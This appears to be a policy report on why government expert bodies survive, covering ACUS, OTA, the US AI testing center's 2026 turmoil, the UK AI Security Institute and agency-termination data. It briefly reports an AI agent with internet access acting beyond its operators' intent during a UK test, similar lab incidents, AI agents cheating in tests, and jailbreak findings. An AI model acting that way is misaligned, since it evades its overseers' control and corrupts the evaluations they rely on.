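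In March 2009, after Cannon had lost his seat, Congress finally provided $1.5 million in a large spending law. ACUS still could not start without a Senate-confirmed chairman. That summer House appropriators rejected an increase the White House had requested, on the grounds that ACUS had no chairman or staff and had spent nothing. Paul Verkuil, a law professor, took office as chairman in April 2010, and the agency held its first full meeting in fifteen years that December. In *The Administrative Conference at Fifty*, Vladeck credits the revival to the diligence of ACUS's supporters.

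### The Administrative Conference in 2026

ACUS has now lasted more than sixteen years since its return. The White House requested $3.43 million for it for fiscal year 2026, enough for 14 full-time employees (U.S. government, *Other Independent Agencies*). Adjusted for inflation, that is probably less than the $2.4 million Congress authorized for 1994. The chairman's post was vacant in January 2025 (ACUS, 2025).

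The agency has continued to work normally in other respects. It adopted at least four recommendations in 2026 (ACUS, *Adoption of Recommendations*, 2026), and in June it announced a new member from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank. In April it sought consultants for six new projects, including one on how agencies process public comments on proposed rules, including their use of AI. Each project pays at most $25,000, and the consultants will present their work in December 2027 or June 2028.

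The Administrative Conference's funding authorization expired in 2011. The House voted 382 to 23 that year to renew it, but the Senate never passed the bill. Congress has continued to fund the Conference anyway.

### Why the Office of Technology Assessment did not return

Congress defunded OTA and ACUS within weeks of each other and repealed neither one's statute, so their statutes cannot explain why only ACUS came back. Rush Holt's 2001 bill to fund OTA had more than twice as many cosponsors as Cannon's 2004 bill for ACUS, which had 35. But Holt was in the minority, while Cannon was in the majority and chaired the subcommittee that handled his bill, so he could schedule hearings and move it forward.

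ACUS's supporters could also promise a working agency for less money than OTA's could. The $1.5 million that ACUS received in 2009 was close to what the Senate had tried to give it in 1995, so it could resume something like its old work. The small sums that OTA's supporters usually requested would have paid for only a fraction of the old office. Cost cannot fully explain why Congress revived only ACUS, since it rejected even these small requests for OTA.

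ACUS also faced less competition from other agencies than OTA did. Sally Katzen, who had overseen federal regulation in the Clinton White House, told Congress in 2010 that no other organization could do what ACUS did. OTA's supporters could not say this as convincingly once GAO had begun to assess technologies. People who wanted better technical advice for Congress could also work to strengthen GAO, whereas ACUS's supporters had no similar alternative.

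ACUS worked on administrative procedure, which few voters or politicians cared about. This made it easy to cut in 1995, but it also let Republicans and Democrats support its return without giving up anything important to them. OTA, by contrast, had written about missile defense, energy and health care, and a revived office would have had to do so again. Scalia told Congress in 2010 that matters of administrative procedure tended to stay "under the radar", and that he was not sure this was all bad, because he worried about interest groups trying to take over the agency's work.

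## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Administrative Conference could return partly because few people in Washington cared about its subject. The US government's AI testing center, by contrast, works on a subject that many people there care about. The center has had three names since 2023. In 2026 it lost two directors in three months and stopped publishing test results. Yet neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has closed it. It is still part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, and its staff still test advanced AI models.

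### From the Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. The order required NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced models, and the institute was meant to do much of that work. Companies took part voluntarily. According to ABC News, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

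President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute continued because the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it without the order. But its future was uncertain, and it was absent from an AI summit in Paris early that year. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged.

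Less than a week after that draft, on June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The center would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating systems for safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). A NIST staff presentation (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, and confirmed that it would stay inside NIST. SSTI, an organization that follows technology policy, noted at the time that the center's tasks still included voluntary agreements with developers.

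Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) called the renaming "more than cosmetic" and linked it to a wider loosening of federal oversight.

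The technical work supports the first view. According to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, the center kept the institute's consortium of more than 280 outside organizations. By April 2026 it had six technical teams, including ones for cyber, chemical and biological risks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave it 17 tasks, which suggests the administration did not want to get rid of it. But some of the new work had little to do with safety. For example, the plan told the center to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

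### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to direct the center, but Burns was gone within days. A department official told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Commerce had decided to go in another direction. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that this happened while Burns was still going through onboarding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes the removal to Burns's ties to the company.

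These accounts are compatible, since a new employee can still be in onboarding on the fourth day. The reason for the removal matters more than what it is called. People at the few companies that build frontier models (the most capable ones) have much of the experience in testing them. An administration that rules out people from one of those companies shortens an already short list of candidates.

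Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Fall resigned in July after about three months. A department official said that everyone had understood the appointment as interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that Fall had resigned, but later in the same letter he cited reports that the White House had forced out both directors (Khanna, 2026).

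NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center. He was already overseeing it, a Commerce spokesperson told Mitchell (2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*), so the change gave the center no additional leadership. Officials said in July that they expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the job was still open in November.

### The halt in publication

The center's public record shrank over the same months. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that its testing continued, but outsiders could no longer easily check which companies had agreed to what.

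In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made the first objection on record from Congress on June 26, when he asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. His letter cites two such evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026.

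The halt was partial. On July 17 CAISI released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model available when it came out in June. Its overall abilities were close to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were close to those of an Anthropic model released four months earlier. It was somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But NIST (2026) cautioned that people who run such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

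Later that month the center and its British counterpart jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model. According to Khanna, they found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Both July reports concerned Chinese models, so the ban may have applied mainly to American ones, or officials may have allowed exceptions.

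Khanna complained that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own action plan had asked for this. The plan told the center to publish such findings only "as appropriate", which lets officials decide what to release.

Secrecy can be justified for some test results. A detailed account of how well a model finds software flaws might help attackers, and Budd himself supported a larger role for the National Security Agency (NSA) in testing. But that risk would hardly justify withholding a finding that a chatbot repeats a foreign government's slogans, and it does not explain why the public could not have summaries with the dangerous details removed.

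The pause continued past the summer. In late November, the newest item under "News and Updates" on the center's page was still the GLM-5.2 assessment from July. Assessments of particular models have mostly stopped appearing, but NIST still publishes work on methods connected with the center, including the draft guide to evaluating uplift and a research post on how AI agents cheat in tests.

### Super intelligence

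By October 12, 2026, the center had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Other agencies have been changing their terminology too. NIST edited its general page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the signing. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page since updated, cites the order as the reason for its new wording.

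This renaming changed little beyond the wording. In 2025 the center's job was to help with "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems", and NIST now uses the same phrase with "SI" in place of "AI". The current mission also includes coordinating tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and securing US dominance of international standards. The last two tasks are closer to trade policy than to safety testing. They may help the center politically, since an administration that dislikes AI regulation can still value an office that argues against it abroad.

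### Who directs the center?

The center formally answers to the director of NIST and, above him, to the Commerce secretary, but the White House has had a growing say since the spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. That would date the invitation to around April, the month of Burns's removal. Members of Congress seem to have disagreed about who was in charge, since Budd addressed his June letter to Kratsios and Cairncross and only copied in Lutnick, while Khanna wrote to Lutnick in August.

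An executive order of June 2 gave some of the most sensitive work to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models and to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Because the center's evaluations are unclassified, the order left it with a marginal role in the testing that mattered most to national-security officials.

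Events that month showed how little influence the center had. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline, and the government later delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, the center was only peripherally involved in either decision. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the controls took effect, and Fall received a briefing and held technical meetings with the company. But the decision came out of a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI czar David Sacks. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's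 office.

In October, Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the people deciding AI policy. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News described a looser arrangement, with an informal reporting line. The plan may have changed, or the Reuters and Associated Press stories may have described different parts of it.

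Critics of these closer ties worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry, including findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to set policy in the public's interest. Supporters hope the closer ties will bring prominence and money.

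Distance from the White House did limit the center's influence. In June the center had test results, but other people made the decisions. But if The Information's account is correct, Kratsios and Cairncross had by then been helping to manage the center for about two months, and it still had little influence. White House attention in that period led to the loss of a director and an order to stop publishing. Having staff inside the White House might work better than having supervisors there, but it would take three senior people out of a small organization that already has no permanent director. That could give the center's expertise more influence while weakening the center itself.

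With the October reorganization, the center also gained more people to report to. That month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. The White House has also announced a Super Intelligence Force and asked the president's outside science council for a report on AI risks. The center could end up supplying facts to all of them, or each may already have its own source.

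### The budget

Congress provided up to $10 million for the center in fiscal year 2026. The center also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology, so Transformer puts its total funding for the year at about $15 million. ABC News puts the center's budget at one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times the center's funding. The comparisons differ largely because ABC News leaves out the loan and Transformer includes it. Both imply a UK budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

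The loan was a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it covered only two years, with half the money for each. After that, the center would have only its existing appropriation unless Congress increased it.

The White House and the industry whose products the center tests are among those who support a larger budget for it, but this support has so far produced little money. Kratsios told a House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which is not surprising, since a company may prefer one competent federal tester to fifty state regulators. Few of the older advice bodies had a wealthy industry asking Congress to enlarge them.

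### The legal basis, and the House bill of June 2026

No act of Congress establishes the center or lists its duties. It exists because the Commerce Department created it and Congress has funded it in annual spending laws, which require very little of it. The department can rename the center, change its mission or choose its director without a vote in Congress, and has done all three. It could probably also merge the center into another part of NIST, subject to any conditions in the spending law.

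The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the center its own statute and a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on June 18, 2026, with cosponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

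The US House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the center to evaluate American and foreign frontier systems, look for ways to prevent tampering and data leaks, and compare US progress with that of rival countries. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers, but it could run classified tests as well as unclassified ones, which would let it take part in the kind of work that the June executive order gave to others. The Commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The center would have no power to make or enforce rules.

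The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million, along with another to remove the limit on experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill. According to Transformer, the obstacle is a House rule that stops new bills from authorizing more than a set ceiling, currently $20 million.

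The section creating the center would also expire five years after the bill's enactment, although the bill authorizes money through fiscal year 2032. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, about three months into that fiscal year.

Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the center from political influence. Against the events of 2026, this particular bill would have given only partial protection:

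- The secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no explicit protection from dismissal. The bill would not have saved Burns's job.
- The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. The choice would at least belong to the director by law, so a White House order to stop publishing would be harder to defend. Information supplied by a company could become public only with the company's consent.
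- The director would have a right to join any White House-led process on AI policy across agencies, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Fall would have had a seat in the discussions about Anthropic, though nobody would have had to follow his advice.
- The secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. Legislators would not have to rely on news reports to learn that it was losing people.

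### Larger proposals and the next Congress

In early June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft of a much broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organizations to audit developers' models and make nonbinding recommendations. The center would also set up a system for reporting serious safety incidents, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

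| | The center in 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million of a loan | $20 million a year authorized, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year authorized, fiscal 2027–2029, plus license fees |
| End date | None, but it needs new money every year | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |
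| Location | NIST | NIST, with an optional study of a move | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Power over companies | None | None | Licenses the auditors that large developers must hire |
| Sources | Roll Call; Transformer | U.S. House of Representatives | ArcaMax; Transformer |

The draft drew opposition over a different provision, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that Democrats in Congress also disliked the provision, while Republicans said the draft's regulation could hold back innovation. Transformer wrote in the summer that the override had left the draft almost no chance of passing in that Congress. After that, the center's supporters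 had reason to prefer a narrow bill, even one that provided a fifth of the money.

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February. The bill would also write the center into law within NIST, according to Briefly's *Tech bills of the week*.

The House bill has apparently not moved since the summer. The last action listed in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is the committee's approval on June 25. Another Republican became a cosponsor in July, according to PRIA's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a bill tracker that lists no vote by the full House.

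By early December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer surveyed them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The regulator would need people who can test models, and the department's existing testers work at the center. The center could become the regulator's technical arm or lose staff and work to this more powerful body.

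The House bill would make it awkward for the center to do technical work for the regulator, because it forbids any government to use information a company shares with the center to regulate that company's related activities. This rule encourages companies to cooperate with voluntary testing, but it would keep a regulator from acting on some of the best evidence available. Congress would probably have to rewrite the rule before giving the center's results to a body that can block a model.

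Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Bills not enacted by then expire, so supporters of the House bill would have to reintroduce it, and any new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the answers Khanna could only request in August, including why the administration removed the center's director and stopped its reports.

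## The UK AI Security Institute and other national AI bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest counterpart to the American center and has several times its budget. Like the center, it has no statutory basis, but it has outlasted both the government that created it and the department that housed it.

### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. He recalls them saying that AI was advancing quickly, with large consequences for jobs and national security, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. A Foundation Model Taskforce had begun work that April, according to OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). In November Sunak announced its successor,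 the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

The institute became a directorate, or internal unit, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A prime minister could have closed it without a vote in Parliament, much as Canada's government closed Arthur Carty's office in 2008.

### How it survived the change of government in 2024

After winning a large majority in July 2024, Labour kept the institute, renamed it and gave it several years of funding. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name, AI Security Institute, in a statement dated February 24, 2025 (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The OECD puts the change in January.

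Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and free speech to others. It would also work more closely with defense and intelligence bodies and start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

The new name changed the emphasis more than the research. Kyle's statement still included the risk that AI models might become dangerous without anyone misusing them. The institute also continued to study how AI influences people, and in 2025 it published a study finding that chatbots can shift political opinions. The renaming came a month after President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, so ministers may also have wanted a name that the Trump administration would prefer, though Kyle did not give this as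 a reason.

The simplest explanation for the institute's survival is that Labour wanted its work to continue. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and a government planning such rules needs people who understand the models. Tony Abbott, by contrast, had promised before his election to close Australia's Climate Commission.

The institute also had few powerful opponents. It can't fine a company or block a product. Its testers look for ways around a model's safeguards and report them to the developer, who can then fix them. In May 2026 they got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice after about six hours. Such findings may embarrass a company, but it also gets skilled testing from the government, so it has less reason to lobby against the institute than against a regulator.

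The institute's links to national security probably helped protect it too. It shares some findings only with government agencies and companies, and The Star reports that its staff include people from the intelligence services. A minister who closed it would have had to explain the loss to those agencies. But this protection was probably stronger after 2025, when Labour built up its security work, than at the election.

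Low cost is a weaker explanation. The institute takes up a tiny part of the government's research budget, but the Office of Technology Assessment was also cheap, and Congress still defunded it.

### Budget and staff

The government's 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In a May 2026 budget memorandum, DSIT (2026) planned to spend £60 million on the institute's research and development in 2026–27. That was £9 million, or 13 percent, less than the year before, even though the department's total research spending was due to rise by 3.5 percent.

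DSIT said the reduction was in line with the Spending Review. The review set capital budgets, which include research, for four years, and £60 million a year for four years is exactly £240 million. The cut may therefore reflect an even split of the settlement more than any loss of favor. Even so, a flat £60 million would buy less each year as prices and salaries rise.

£60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate The Star uses. The Star also reports £360 million in government backing for the institute, a total that probably includes money from before the 2025 review.

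According to the department's annual report, published in July (DSIT, 2026), the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. The Star reports roughly 100 employees of all kinds. The annual report is the better source for the number of technical staff, but the total headcount remains uncertain.

### The end of its host department

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026 and within days abolished DSIT, less than three and a half years after Sunak created it. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), and is now part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

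The move spared the institute some of the confusion that followed elsewhere. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes a digital policy consultant who had given up on getting any work done before September or October. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that some policy areas had still not been assigned to a department and that some former DSIT staff did not know where they would work. The institute's destination had been clear since July, although on November 30 its website still listed it under the abolished department.

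The AI Security Institute's new position gives it better access to the prime minister. In late November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham directly in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports his remarks alongside the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The US center's leaders had no comparable public role that autumn.

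This kind of access depends on who is prime minister. Carty also started in the Canadian prime minister's department, but the next prime minister moved him out within months.

The institute's leadership changed during the same period. Adam Beaumont, a former official at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were directors by the end of November. Jade Leung, who was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, left those full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This was a lot of turnover for a small organization, but it caused no public dispute over who should be in charge, unlike the changes at the US center.

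The institute also had an accident in 2026, when an AI agent with internet access did things its operators had not intended during a test. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister told Parliament that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and was adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar incidents that summer, which probably made it harder to single out the institute. An opponent could still have used the accident to argue for closing it, but ministers defended its work.

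### Seventeen days without new models

The institute has no legal right to see a company's models. This mattered little for most of its history because the leading developers cooperated. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and held back a public release, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published findings six days later.

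In September the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days. On October 12 the British government said the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

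The institute kept its budget, staff and ministerial support, but it lost access to new models because of a foreign government's request to foreign companies.

An act that only established the institute would not have prevented this, and a government with a majority could usually repeal it, as happened in Canada. A legal power to demand models would address the problem more directly, but an American company might then have to choose between obeying British law and following a White House request.

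Ministers were slow to seek statutory powers for the institute. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, Clark replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, and made no commitment (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach.

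The government had already proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the government will need skilled testers, which would be a reason to keep the institute. But companies that now welcome voluntary testing might oppose the institute if it helped enforce the law.

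Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute depend less on early access. It could help build a British industry of independent AI testers, for example by supporting Inspect, its free evaluation software, which other governments' institutes and outside evaluators already use. The institute would then have users who would notice if it closed, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment had such users mainly among committee leaders. But the institute would need a wider mandate, and the same technical staff would have to do more work, a danger Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge.

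### The legal footing of other institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. Lloyd (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence* that the UK institute coordinates an international network on testing methods and has cooperation agreements with the American and Singaporean bodies. Most of these bodies, like Britain's, rest on a government decision, though the European Union and South Korea have gone further.

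The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision in January 2024 and placed it in the department responsible for digital policy. The office is partly a regulator because it carries out the Commission's job of enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act, which became law later that year. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and, under the act's original timetable, impose fines from August 2026. It could reorganize the office, but dropping the enforcement duties would require a change in EU law, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

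South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a weak statutory basis. Under Article 12, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety research institute. The article also lists the institute's tasks and lets the government fund it. A minister could apparently close the institute without repealing anything. In this respect it resembles the discretionary advisory committees in the United States.

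The table leaves out the US center. A dash means no comparable figure is available. The resources shown cover different periods and kinds of spending.

| Body | Founding instrument | Host | Resources | Change of main governing party since founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision, 2023 | Cabinet Office; DSIT until July 2026 | £60 million for research in 2026–27; over 100 technical staff | Yes, July 2024 |
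| EU AI Office | Commission decision, January 2024; duties under the AI Act | European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025 | No; same Commission president |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Government decision, November 2024; AI Basic Act permits it | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | — | Yes, June 2025 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Government decision, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | — | No |
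| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government decision, November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | No |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Government designation of an existing center, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host center, announced in 2022 | No |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Government decision, November 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million announced | No |

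A host organization can protect an institute in ways its founding instrument does not. Singapore's institute grew out of an existing university center, and South Korea's and Japan's belong to established public organizations. If one of these governments lost interest, the host might keep some of the staff by moving them to other projects. But the institute could also gradually disappear within its host without an announced closure.

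### Which bodies have faced a change of government

Many of the older advice bodies ended soon after a different party took power. Japan and Canada have changed prime ministers since founding their institutes, but the main governing party has stayed the same. In the UK, Burnham also replaced a leader of his own party, but his arrival disrupted the institute's surroundings more than the 2024 election, which changed the governing party.

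AI institutes in three countries have been tested by a change of governing party, in Britain in 2024, the United States in January 2025 and South Korea in June 2025. South Korea's institute opened under President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, came from the rival Democratic Party, which had already joined Yoon's party in voting for the AI Basic Act.

All three institutes survived a change of governing party, but three cases are too few to show that such bodies are safe. If each had only an even chance of surviving, all three would still survive one time in eight. The British and South Korean cases were fairly mild tests, because the incoming parties had already supported government work on AI safety. The American institute's survival is stronger evidence, because Trump had revoked the executive order behind it.

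Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. The settlement that funds the institute's research runs until spring 2030, but a new government could reopen it in its first budget.

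## What predicts whether an expert body survives

Three AI institutes have survived a change of governing party, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how often government bodies end. Political scientists have measured this since the 1970s. Most of their studies cover many kinds of agencies but leave out advisory bodies, so the results are only a rough guide to whether science-advice bodies survive. However, the studies include bodies that survived unnoticed, which a list of famous closures would miss.

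### How often government bodies end

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) lists 175 US agencies that existed in 1923 and finds that 148 of them still existed in 1973. If surviving agencies have the same chance h of ending each year (the hazard rate), the share that survives 50 years is (1 − h)^50. Setting this equal to 148/175 gives an h of about 0.0033, or one agency in 300 each year.

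Kaufman's method made agencies look safer than they were. Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that it missed every agency created after 1923 that had ended by 1973. It also covered only agencies inside the executive departments, and these may be more durable than others. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) add in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Kaufman's list consisted largely of bodies that carried out core state functions.

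Lewis used the US government's manual, which lists agencies that have ended, to count 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 percent) were gone. *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article gives 62 percent.

To find the annual hazard rate for Lewis's agencies, we divide the number of endings by the total number of years that all the agencies existed. Lewis's data cover 251 endings and 6,550 agency-years, or about 15 years per agency, which gives a rate of 3.8 percent. This is more than ten times Kaufman's rate. Annualizing the 41 percent survival share over 51 years, the method used for Kaufman's data, would give 1.7 percent, less than half the correct rate. That method fails here because the agencies did not all start in 1946. One created in 1990 had only seven years in which to end, so its survival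 to 1997 is weak evidence of its chances over half a century.

The same division applies to later studies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalyzed Lewis's data after removing agencies meant to be temporary. Boin and colleagues followed 63 federal New Deal bodies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) studied 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers.

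| Source | Bodies | Endings | Agency-years | Yearly rate | What counts as an ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US agencies alive in 1923 | 27 by 1973 | — | 0.3% | Gone by 1973 |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946–1997 | 251 | 6,550 | 3.8% | Elimination, or a new name, location and functions together |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same agencies | 227 | 6,299 | 3.6% | Much the same |
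| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies, followed to 2007 | 47 | 1,854 | 2.5% | Abolition, merger or split |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK bodies, 1985–2008 | 420 | 5,713 | 7.4% | Abolition, merger, split or replacement |
| Bloomberg Government | About 1,000 US advisory committees, average year since 1997 | 39 a year | — | About 4% | Closure in the government's database |

The British rate is so high partly because Greasley and Hanretty define an ending broadly. In 2003, for example, the government dissolved the Apple and Pear Research Council and gave its work to the Horticultural Development Council. Greasley and Hanretty count the research council as ended and the development council as a survivor, even though the research continued.

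Whether the US AI center has survived also depends on the definition. It has had three names but has stayed in the same agency, so by Lewis's definition it has never ended. Greasley and Hanretty argue that a new name alone can destroy the reputation a body has built, and on a strict version of that view the 2023 institute has already ended twice. None of these datasets would record the center's loss of two directors or the order to stop publishing.

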